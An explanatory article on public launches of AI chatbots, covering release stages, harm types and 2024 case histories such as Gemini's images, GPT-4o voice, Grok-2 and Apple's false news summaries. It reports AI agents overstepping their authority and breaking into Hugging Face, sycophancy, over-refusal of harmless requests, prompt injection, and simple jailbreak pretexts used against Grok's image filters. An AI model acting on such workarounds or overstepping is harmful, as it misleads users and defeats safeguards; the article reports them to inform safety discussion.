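# Public launches of AI chatbots and the safety questions they raise

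## How a chatbot is released to the public

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most public chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that a developer trains on large amounts of text and then trains further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta release new models to the public mainly in chatbots, or in assistants that can also act for their users, for example by sending email or buying things. A launch is when the developer first offers such a product, or a new model or feature in it, to people outside the company.

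ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to OpenAI figures reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, up from 650 million the previous October, according to *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Monthly counts include occasional users whom weekly counts miss, so the gap between the two products is probably wider than these figures suggest. At this scale, a harm can matter even if its prevalence (the share of all real conversations, outputs or users in which it occurs) is tiny. For example, a harm that reached one in ten thousand ChatGPT users each week would reach 120,000 people.

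### Model and product

ChatGPT is a product, and the model is one part of it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a general-purpose model, first GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, connected to a content filter. Such filters are often classifiers, separate models that label inputs or outputs, for example as harmful or harmless. A company may also add standing instructions, a memory of earlier conversations, connections to other services and rules about who may sign up. Some of these parts are safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent or limit harm. Training a model to refuse some requests and banning accounts are also safeguards.

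The harm a behaviour does depends on where it happens. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance. For a chatbot, the change of setting is often a new connection, such as access to a mailbox, which lets the model send a foolish email that it could otherwise only draft.

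OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model GPT-6 Astra in two products. A system card is a report in which a developer describes the safety tests and safeguards of a model or product. The products were Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and dots, always-on assistants that have their own computer and browser and work through the user's accounts. In one test, a dot received a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last one. The limits of its authority changed along the way, often without the user saying so explicitly. OpenAI flagged moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. No run ended in a severe breach. The model was the same throughout, and the problem would rarely arise in a product that starts afresh for every task.

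A product can also make up for a model's weaknesses. In a separate test of office work, OpenAI found that Astra caused fewer unintended outcomes, such as sharing a dashboard too widely, when the product asked the user for confirmation and an automated reviewer checked risky steps.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's position that claims about software safety are meaningless without considering the setting where the software operates, and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. This is too strong for some tests. OpenAI runs many of its refusal tests on the bare model, and adding a filter can only reduce the number of harmful answers that get through. The objection applies when the product adds something the bare model lacked, such as access to a mailbox or an audience of teenagers.

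### The steps of a launch

Large developers tend to follow similar steps when they release a chatbot, though no rule fixes the order. OpenAI's releases of Astra and dots in the autumn of 2026 illustrate most of these steps.

At first, only the company's employees can use the model, and the company can still stop a job, lock away a saved copy of the model or abandon the release. OpenAI restricted the use of Astra for a while even inside the company, and required it to pass blocking evaluations, which are tests that a model must pass before the company will release it. A monitoring system also pages staff who can halt the model's work. OpenAI took these precautions because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. A model can harm people outside the company even when only employees have access to it.

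Next the company gives access to outside testers, either specialist firms or individual experts, and can end that access at any time. Much of their work is red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. Before dots came out, red-teamers from inside and outside OpenAI posed as co-workers and marketplace websites and tried to extract data from made-up workspaces. Their attempts to move data from a company address to a Gmail address failed, but they found weaknesses in how a dot handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios. It launched with some known vulnerabilities still open because it judged that an attacker would need considerable preparation to exploit them.

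A limited release then gives access to a restricted group, such as invited testers, vetted organisations or paying subscribers. Companies call it an alpha, a beta or a preview. OpenAI first released Astra to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers due to follow within days, according to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities stayed limited to a small group of trusted testers. At this stage the company usually knows who its users are and can close any or all of their accounts without affecting the wider public.

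In a staged rollout, a company widens access in steps, with time between them to watch for problems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI released dots to subscribers paying $100 a month in September and to those paying $20 on 2 December. The same day, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also announced the service for the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Safety hardly figures in the public reasons Forlini reports for the delay. OpenAI told reporters that eager early users had helped it make dots more reliable and capable, and one of its executives had said in November that a mass release would need a breakthrough in computing efficiency. A slow rollout therefore doesn't prove that a company is being cautious, and a limited release can still be large, since ChatGPT now has more than 100 million paying subscribers.

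General release opens the product to anyone who signs up, in the countries the company serves and on the plans that include the product. The company can still ban users, switch off a feature or roll back to an earlier version. But it cannot recall answers that people have copied or emails that an assistant has sent, and withdrawing a version at this stage disrupts the work and habits of many people.

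A company keeps updating a chatbot for existing users as long as the product is available. It sometimes runs an A/B test first, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. The company can usually roll an update back if it has kept the earlier version running or ready to run. Safety documents change as well. OpenAI amended Astra's system card on three days in its first month, when it expanded on the limitations of its alignment tests, corrected health scores that came from a faulty configuration, and added appendices on two further models and on dots. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that businesses that build on someone else's model cannot freeze a configuration once they have checked it, because the model's owner may update it outside their control.

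### Where the model runs

How much of a release a company can withdraw depends mainly on whose computers hold the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the release options on a six-level scale, based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What people outside the company get | Example |
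|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or samples that the company picks | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system as time passes | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | A website or app that runs on the developer's servers | ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | A connection through which their own programs can use the model | GPT-3 at its first release |
| Downloadable | The weights, without every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
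| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

A hosted chatbot falls between a fully closed release and a fully open one, somewhat nearer the closed end. The public uses the model on the company's machines, so the company can watch for abuse, limit how much each person uses and revoke access. However, outside researchers can see only what goes in and what comes out, and power stays with the few firms able to run such systems. If the weights can be downloaded, researchers can study the model properly, but anyone can remove its safety controls without the developer seeing, and the developer can't recall the model. Plans to host a model first and release its weights later can also fail. Stability AI meant to do this with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

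The second level doesn't fit the scale well because it describes a timetable, while the others describe forms of access. Solaiman accounts for this by noting that GPT-2, which began as a staged release, might count as downloadable today.

### GPT-2, ChatGPT and the rivals

In 2016, internet trolls fed offensive phrases to Tay, a Microsoft bot on Twitter, until it produced offensive tweets of its own. Microsoft removed it and apologised. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) mention the episode in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, their account of OpenAI's much more guarded release of GPT-2.

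OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, in stages because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. The smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, came out in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Larger versions tended to write more reliably, so OpenAI reasoned that what it learned from a smaller one could guide its decision about the next. Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied disinformation, extremist use, bias and the detection of machine-written text.

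OpenAI also watched public forums, where it found people discussing misuse but little sign of anyone acting on it. This offers limited reassurance. Solaiman and colleagues concede that states and skilled criminal groups are hard to observe, and these groups had the most resources to misuse the model. OpenAI also could not reverse any step of the release, because anyone could download what it had published. The policy became less effective over time as students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University built their own replicas, and the Brown group published theirs.

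OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 without releasing the model's weights. OpenAI (2022) called the launch a "research preview", but use was free, and access was much closer to that of a general release than a closed trial. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and sometimes complied with harmful instructions. It also expected its content filter to miss some unsafe material and block some harmless material. It asked users to report problems, with a contest for up to $500 in credits, and described the launch as a step in iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive systems to the public partly to learn their risks from real use.

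A million people signed up for ChatGPT within days of its release, according to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*. In the same week, Popular Science's *OpenAI's new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* reported that ChatGPT still produced misinformation and that users could manipulate it into giving dangerous responses. Other companies were holding back similar systems. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that DeepMind had decided for security reasons not to release its chatbot Sparrow, and that Google was offering its LaMDA only in a test environment.

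Companies became less restrained about releasing chatbots in 2023. Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing, in February, and Google opened Bard, which it later renamed Gemini, in March. Anthropic's Claude opened to the public in July, and Meta AI and xAI's Grok appeared in the autumn. Most were at first available only through a waiting list, in a few countries or to paying subscribers. During 2024 these companies widened access and added features such as voice and image generation.

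### Three kinds of harm

Gipiškis and colleagues define harm as damage or loss to people, property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Sorting chatbot harms by who causes them and who suffers them is useful because this largely determines how a company can find out about them.

Misuse is harm that a user does to others with the system's help, such as by committing fraud or planning an attack. The user wants the harmful answer and will work to get it, often with a jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. These users also hide what they are doing, so a company has to look for them.

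A chatbot can harm its user without anyone intending it, for example by encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, or by fostering emotional dependence. OpenAI sets stricter limits in these areas, among others, for users under 18. One cause of such harm is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. Few people complain about flattery, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that a chatbot is safe.

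The system itself can also make errors or take unwanted actions, such as giving a false medical answer, deleting a file or making a purchase that nobody authorised. These failures include prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page and the assistant follows them against its user's wishes. Users have good reason to report such failures, if they notice them.

The categories overlap in some cases. A person in despair who jailbreaks a chatbot to learn a method of suicide is using a technique of misuse, but the case counts as harm to the user because the user is the victim.

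### The kinds of evidence

Case histories show in detail how a particular launch went wrong, though failures attract more attention than uneventful launches. Researchers can use theory to work out when releasing early should be better than waiting, given their assumptions. Before release, testers give a model hard cases under controlled conditions, but OpenAI warns that the error rates in its tests do not represent average use. Experiments with users can establish cause and effect, but only for the outcomes the researchers chose to measure. Counting problems after release comes closest to measuring how common they are, but the companies hold most of the data. Employees' testimony, lawsuits and regulators' files can reveal what a company knew before a launch, though this information often comes from people with a stake in the dispute.

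## Case histories of launches in 2024

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Apple each launched a well-known chatbot, assistant or feature in 2024, but their approaches differed. Google and Anthropic released theirs directly to the public. OpenAI made its new model's text features available to everyone and held back the voice features. xAI and Apple labeled their products "beta" but offered them to any customer with the right subscription or device.

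The table lists the launches in date order. The last column shows the number of days from the first public report of a problem to the company's first change, so it excludes any time the problem existed before that report. Dates are in 2024 unless the table gives another year.

| Launch | Opened | Safety information | First reported problem | First change | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
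| Google's Gemini images | Early February | Google's account of the failure, 23 February | 21 February: historical figures of the wrong race | 22 February: pause on images of people | 1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 13 May (text); 30 July (voice alpha); 24 September (voice for all Plus and Team subscribers) | Scorecard, 13 May; system card, 8 August | 15 May: Scarlett Johansson's objection to an older voice | 19 May: voice withdrawn | 4 |
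| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June | Model card addendum, 20 June | None comparable | None | n/a |
| xAI's Grok-2 beta | 13 August | None in the launch post | 14 August: nude images | 15 August: nudity apparently blocked | 1 |
| Apple Intelligence | 28 October | Technical report, before the launch | 21 November: false "Netanyahu arrested" alert | 16 January 2025: news summaries suspended | 56 |

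### Google's Gemini images

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gives the company's account of what followed. The chatbot made the pictures with a separate Google model, Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to avoid the known failings of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Raghavan mentions no earlier trial with a smaller group of users.

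Google's Gemini image tool had been out for almost three weeks when complaints surged on social media on 21 February. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) describes pictures that showed the US Founding Fathers, other colonial figures and the pope as people of colour. Other users complained that they could hardly get Gemini to draw a white man. Elon Musk, who owns the rival company xAI, called Gemini "woke" and "racist". The next morning, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

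Google gave two causes. It had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want everyone to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests that already determine what the people should look like, such as the Founding Fathers or "a white veterinarian with a dog". The second cause was that the model became far more cautious over time than Google intended. It treated some harmless requests as sensitive and refused them, which would explain why some users couldn't get any picture of a white man.

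Both faults came from attempts to prevent harm or offence. A tester who tried only open-ended requests, such as the dog walker, would have seen the variety that Google wanted. Testers need to ask for people of a particular group or period to find the misplaced variety, and to make harmless requests that look a little like sensitive ones to find the over-caution. Raghavan doesn't specify whether the over-caution developed before or after the launch. If it developed after, no test before release could have caught it.

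Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people within about a day of the first wave of complaints. It could do this without affecting the rest of the app because it ran the feature on its own servers. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but he wouldn't promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o and its delayed voice

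OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May as a single model that could take in text, audio, images and video and produce text, audio and images. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the public could at first only send the model text and images and get text back. Free users got this access immediately, and ChatGPT Plus subscribers got higher limits. OpenAI held back the audio because it presented "a variety of novel risks", and promised Plus subscribers an alpha version within weeks.

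ChatGPT already had a voice mode, which chained three models. One turned the user's speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote an answer, and a third turned the answer into speech. The process took 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, and the model that wrote the answer received no information about the user's tone of voice. GPT-4o processed the audio directly and could respond in about a third of a second. The old voice mode was still in the app, so users could easily mistake it for the new one. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the difference between what OpenAI had shown and what it had released was "catching out a lot of people".

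The first dispute after the launch concerned Sky, one of ChatGPT's five existing voices. Users said it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her* (Grantham-Philips, 2024). OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives the company's timeline. Sky had been in ChatGPT since 25 September 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Johansson earlier that month to become a sixth voice, and she had declined. He asked again on 10 May 2024, three days before the launch. OpenAI discussed her concerns with her team from 15 May and withdrew Sky on 19 May.

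OpenAI said Sky was the natural voice of another actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson. Johansson called the voice "eerily similar" to her own and said the company took it down only after she hired a lawyer, who contacted Altman, according to Gerut (2024), in *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel*. Tests of the new model could not have prevented this dispute, which was about how OpenAI had chosen a voice and dealt with Johansson. The voice had been available for almost eight months before the publicity of the launch made it a problem.

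In late June OpenAI delayed the voice alpha by a month. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, it said it was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, working on the user experience, and preparing its computers to serve millions of people in real time. Only the work on refusals is plainly about safety, and outsiders can't tell how much of the delay it accounted for. A few users then got the new voice by accident. *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* (Willison, 2024) describes one user's recording of the model telling a spooky story with its own thunder effects. OpenAI confirmed the mistake. Few people were involved, but a company can't limit who gets access if the software enforcing those limits fails.

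The alpha of the voice features began on 30 July with a small number of Plus subscribers, and OpenAI planned to add more over the following weeks. Before it began, more than 100 outside red-teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, had tested the features, Axios (2024) reported. OpenAI allowed only preset voices and ran a classifier that cut the model off if it strayed from them. It also instructed the model not to sing, although the model had sung in the May demonstration.

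All Plus and Team subscribers were due to get Advanced Voice Mode in the week of 24 September, 134 days after its announcement, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*. It was not initially available in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway or Liechtenstein. Plus users in all of these places except the UK got it on 22 October, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024). Many abilities OpenAI had demonstrated in May were still missing in late September.

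OpenAI published its safety information in two parts. On 13 May it released a short scorecard that rated the model's risk as medium for persuasion and low in three other areas, and it promised a system card. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) followed on 8 August, 87 days after the text launch and nine days after the voice alpha began. It dates the outside red teaming from early March to late June, so this work continued for about six weeks after the public had the text model. Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, also assessed the model after the text launch.

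OpenAI had finished its own tests of GPT-4o for the most severe risks before the launch on 13 May, although employees later described pressure on the testers. Much of the later red teaming concerned audio that the public couldn't yet use. But for almost three months, anyone judging the text model had only a scorecard and a few paragraphs to go on. OpenAI handled voice in a better order, testing it, delaying it, limiting access and publishing most of its findings before the feature reached all subscribers. GPT-4o caused more serious alarm in 2025, when an update to the text model, long after its launch, made it sycophantic.

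### Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public on 20 June without a staged rollout. The model was free on Anthropic's website and iPhone app that day, with higher limits for subscribers, and developers could get it directly from Anthropic or through Amazon and Google. Anthropic also introduced Artifacts, which it called a preview, a window beside the conversation where users could see and edit code, documents or website designs that Claude had made. It planned to release a smaller and a larger model in the same family later in the year.

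Anthropic released the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, a short supplement to its report on the previous generation, alongside the model. Anthropic classed the model at AI Safety Level 2, its category for models that it judges not to pose a risk of catastrophic harm. The company's policy called for a full set of dangerous-capability tests only after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing used to train a model that also accounts for better training methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short of that increase, but Anthropic still tested it for weapons-related knowledge, hacking and autonomous work, and reported that it stayed below the company's thresholds for concern.

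The addendum also reports on over-caution, the kind of mistake that had embarrassed Google four months earlier. On toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the new model correctly refused 96.4%, up from 92.0% for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's previous best. It wrongly refused 11.0% of the harmless WildChat prompts, down from 11.9%. On XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, wrong refusals fell from 8.3% to 1.7%. One wrong refusal in nine harmless WildChat prompts is still a lot, but Anthropic had measured the problem before the launch and published the result.

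Before the launch, Anthropic also gave a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, which tested it and shared the results with its American counterpart. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this a rare move and reported that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were understood to have given the institute any models so far. METR initially explored how well the model could work on its own. The addendum doesn't contain the British results, so readers had to trust that they were reassuring. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version before Anthropic released it on 22 October, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* records.

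No scandal comparable to those at Google, xAI or Apple followed. The testing may have helped, and Anthropic had also used advice from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to update its classifiers. But Claude couldn't generate shocking images for users to share or speak in a voice like a film star's, and it didn't put text on people's lock screens under a newspaper's name. A careless company could also have released a text chatbot that summer without making the news.

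### xAI's Grok-2 and the Flux image model

xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August to Premium and Premium+ subscribers of X, the social network that Musk also owns. xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024) called it an "early preview" and invited subscribers to update their app "in order to beta test" it. Access for outside developers was to follow later in the month. People outside the company had in fact used an early version already, because xAI had entered it under the name "sus-column-r" in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of anonymous models and vote for the better one. That trial tested how much people liked Grok's text and had nothing to do with its images.

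The launch post reports benchmark scores at length but no safety test results. According to the post, xAI's staff compared pairs of answers, mainly to judge how well Grok followed instructions and whether it got facts right. X showed new users a notice that Grok might "confidently provide factually incorrect information", but this did not address concerns about the images Grok produced.

xAI hadn't made the image generator itself. When a user asked Grok for a picture, it came from FLUX.1, a model by Black Forest Labs, a German startup that had launched only on 1 August. xAI wrote that it was "experimenting" with the model. Using a supplier's model meant that either company could restrict the images. Black Forest Labs could train Flux to avoid some content, and xAI could filter what users asked for or what came back. Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits* judged that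 Black Forest Labs had built in few of the guardrails that its competitors used, and suggested that this might be what had attracted Musk. Fortune (2024) likewise thought the lack of substantial guardrails was deliberate.

Black Forest Labs' terms of service barred users from infringing intellectual property and from passing an image off as a photograph of a real event. But such terms take effect only after an image exists, and only if someone enforces them. xAI chose Flux and decided to offer it to X's subscribers, so xAI was mainly responsible for what they could make with it, whatever safeguards Flux lacked.

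Complaints about elections came within the week. NPR's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* describes how reporters got Grok to produce what looked like security-camera footage of people stuffing ballots into drop boxes. The subject was sensitive because false stories about such "ballot mules" had spread widely after the 2020 US presidential election, and the next election was less than three months away. Grok also made pictures that appeared to show the candidates, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, holding guns. ChatGPT refused when NPR gave it the same ballot-box prompt.

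Eddie Perez, who had worked on information integrity at Twitter (now X), asked why anyone would release such a tool so close to an election. The images still had garbled text and unnatural lighting, and Grok rendered Harris's face poorly, but Perez said that someone who wanted to deceive people could fix such flaws with ordinary design software before posting. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had tested several rival image generators that February and found that the safeguards on all of them failed some of the time, despite stricter written policies. NPR showed that Grok could make convincing material for election lies, but it didn't find that anyone had used the pictures to mislead voters.

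Grok had limits, but they were inconsistent. In reporters' tests collected by Axios, Business Insider could not get pictures of someone robbing a bank or breaking into the Capitol, while The Guardian got pictures of Harris, a congresswoman and the singer Taylor Swift in lingerie. One analyst used a very simple jailbreak to get violent images, telling Grok that he was doing "medical or crime scene analysis". According to GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?*, xAI hadn't published its detailed content policies, so users couldn't check what was allowed.

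Grok's image restrictions seemed to change from day to day. On Wednesday 14 August users were posting nude images that they said came from Grok, but on Thursday NPR could not produce any. By Friday Grok refused to draw people holding guns. NPR got round this by asking for a "model gun". Asking for a "banana gun", which Grok had suggested, also produced realistic guns, some with a banana. X didn't answer NPR's questions, and the reporters couldn't tell whether X or Black Forest Labs was making the changes. Musk reposted users' images and called Grok "the most fun AI in the world!"

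The table therefore shows one day for both Gemini and Grok-2, but the companies responded very differently. Google apologised, explained what had happened and stopped Gemini from generating images of people. xAI kept the feature running and closed some gaps without announcing it, so only someone who repeated the same prompts on successive days would have noticed.

### Apple Intelligence and the false headlines

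Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features built into Apple's phones, tablets and computers. It reached ordinary users on 28 October with iOS 18.1 and the matching updates for other devices. Johnson (2024) reported that developers and volunteers testing unfinished software had already been using it for months. At first it worked only on recent devices set to US English. Support for the UK and several other English-speaking countries followed in December. Apple also held back image generation and a connection to ChatGPT until December, and a more capable version of its assistant Siri until later (Apple, 2024).

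Before the October launch, Apple published *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, a technical report on the models that also discusses the company's approach to responsible AI. The press release for the launch has a section on privacy. The release describes notification summaries, which condense a stack of alerts into a line or two on the lock screen, as a way to see what matters most, but it includes no warning that the summaries could be wrong.

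On 21 November a journalist posted a summary of three New York Times alerts by Apple's notification feature. It began "Netanyahu arrested", but the newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. In mid-December, the week the feature came to the UK, it summarised BBC alerts with the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom police had arrested over the murder of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The same notification summarised two other stories correctly, about Syria and South Korea, so it gave readers no reason to doubt the false summary. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment publicly.

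On 2 January, according to AppleInsider, another summary contained the false claim that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, when he had won only his semi-final. The BBC complained again the next day. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had already called on Apple to drop the news summaries. Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta* reports Apple's reply in January that the features were "in beta" and that an update would make clearer which text was a summary. Critics objected that a label would leave the false headlines in place. After another error, involving a Washington Post story, Apple suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps. Willison (2024) dates the news to 16 January, 56 days after the Netanyahu alert and nearly five weeks after the BBC's first complaint.

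Even then, Apple first made the change in a test version of the next update, iOS 18.3, so people on the ordinary version had to wait for that update. Willison understood that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries, and Apple's technical report describes a model of about 3 billion parameters for that sort of use. Unlike Google, Apple may therefore have had to release new software to stop its feature. This explains at most a few days or weeks of the delay, because Apple spent most of the time before 16 January defending the feature or not responding.

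Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple's AI news summaries to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. No developer can meet that standard. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC that only human oversight could guarantee that a model's inventions don't get through. Apple eventually chose a more practical answer, removing summaries where a false one could spread misinformation under a publisher's name and keeping them in italics for other apps.

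### What the word "beta" changed

The label mattered most at OpenAI, where it came with an actual limit on the number of users. OpenAI first gave the voice alpha to a small group of subscribers and told them it would expand access based on what it learned. The text version of GPT-4o had no such label and was available to free users immediately.

Grok-2's beta was open to anyone who paid for X, which Musk advertised at $8 a month. Subscribers posted its images publicly, so the images also reached people who had never signed up for a test or seen the notice about factual errors. The word "beta" probably lowered subscribers' expectations, but it didn't help voters who came across a fake picture of a ballot box.

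Apple used the word "beta" in two ways. It first described test versions of the whole operating system, run by developers and volunteers who had chosen unfinished software. In September Apple (2024) announced that Apple Intelligence would be "available in beta" the following month, this time as part of an ordinary update for anyone with a suitable device. The press release of 28 October no longer used the word. Users could recognise a summary by a small icon and could report a bad one, but Apple did not make the beta status and the risk of errors more prominent until the January test version, as Cult of Mac noted. By then Apple had already cited the beta status in its own defence. That defence did not help the BBC, which had not joined any test and whose name appeared above the false headline.

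Google did not mention a beta in its account of the Gemini feature, and Anthropic applied the word "preview" to Artifacts, not to the model. Google still acted faster than Apple, which had called its product a beta. Five launches are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest questions to ask when a company announces a beta: how many people can use it, whether others will see what it produces, whether the company can stop it quickly, and whether the company has named anything that would make it do so. OpenAI's promise to expand "based on what we learn" is better than nothing, but it sets no standard that an outsider could check.

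### The limits of case histories

A well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and often explain how it happened. Google's account of Gemini, for example, taught people who test image generators to try requests where variety would be wrong. Cases are much worse evidence of how often launches fail. Companies released many other models and features in 2024, but most attracted little attention, so nobody writes their histories. Four of the five launches here are well known because something went wrong, so even with the quiet launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a contrast, the selection overrepresents failures.

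Press attention is also a poor measure of harm. The dispute over Sky made headlines around the world because it involved a film star, Johansson, who also had the clearest grievance. Musk helped turn Gemini's pictures into a political quarrel. The false Mangione alert misrepresented a broadcaster, which reported repeatedly on its own complaint. Someone whose delusion is encouraged by a chatbot, or who gets bad medical advice from one in private, has no such platform and may not realise that anything has gone wrong.

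The reports seldom include the total number of outputs. Apple didn't disclose how many complaints about summaries it had received or how many summaries its devices had written. Twenty false headlines would be a very bad record for a thousand summaries but a very good one for a hundred million. Google didn't give a count of bad pictures either. Even individual errors can be hard to confirm. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot of the Netanyahu alert, and NPR had only users' own accounts of the nude images they posted.

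Databases of AI incidents have the same problems because they draw on the press. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, lists the Mangione and Netanyahu alerts as a single incident and attaches the BBC (2024) article on the first complaint. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but it means the number of entries doesn't measure how many errors occurred or how many people saw them.

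Comparisons between the five launches are also weak because the products differed in almost everything that might matter, including what they could produce, how many people used them and how reporters felt about their owners. Nobody can tell from these cases whether Grok-2 would have caused less trouble after an alpha test like the voice product's, or whether Apple would have caught the false headlines with another month of testing. Researchers tried to count the harmful pictures when Grok's image editing caused a much larger scandal in 2026, but nobody did so for Grok-2 in August 2024.

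## The arguments for early release and for waiting

Disputes about when to release a chatbot rest largely on argument, because case histories can't settle how long a company should wait. People who favour early release think that companies can learn much of what matters only from real use. Those who favour waiting object that the public is harmed while companies learn. A third group wants companies to learn from real use on a small scale first. The three groups disagree partly about values, but also about how common a harm is, how quickly a company notices it and whether anyone can undo it.

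### Iterative deployment

OpenAI has argued for iterative deployment for years. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) called for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted people and institutions to have time to get to know the systems, adapt the economy and pass regulations "while the stakes are relatively low". It also thought that planning without experience was very difficult, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Sam Altman similarly wrote in *Three Observations* that launching products "early and often" gives society and the technology time to develop together.

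OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by early March 2025, ties the case for early release to how AI progresses. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, a company can learn how to make the next one safe by watching how people use the current one. If AGI arrives in a sudden leap, those lessons are less useful, and it makes sense to practise for the leap by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect a leap and now expects a series of steps.

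The economist Joshua Gans offers a formal version of the case for early use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, imagines a planner who chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ, AI also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner can discover the damage in the first period only if people use AI, and the more they use it, the likelier the discovery. If the planner can then stop all use, adopting fully at the start is worth

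b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ is the weight on the second period. This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (The manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from the payoff.) Suppose, for illustration, that b is 1, d is 3 and δ is 0.9. A planner who ignored learning would adopt AI only if the probability of damage were below 33%. The value of learning raises that limit to 49%, so early use can be worthwhile even when the planner expects it to do more harm than good at first.

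Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, collected objections to OpenAI's position. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, called it "reckless experimenting on the public" and warned that people could meet harmful capabilities before the company had dealt with them. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes, and doubted that OpenAI's next systems would differ so little from earlier ones. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release of GPT-2, thought OpenAI was treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

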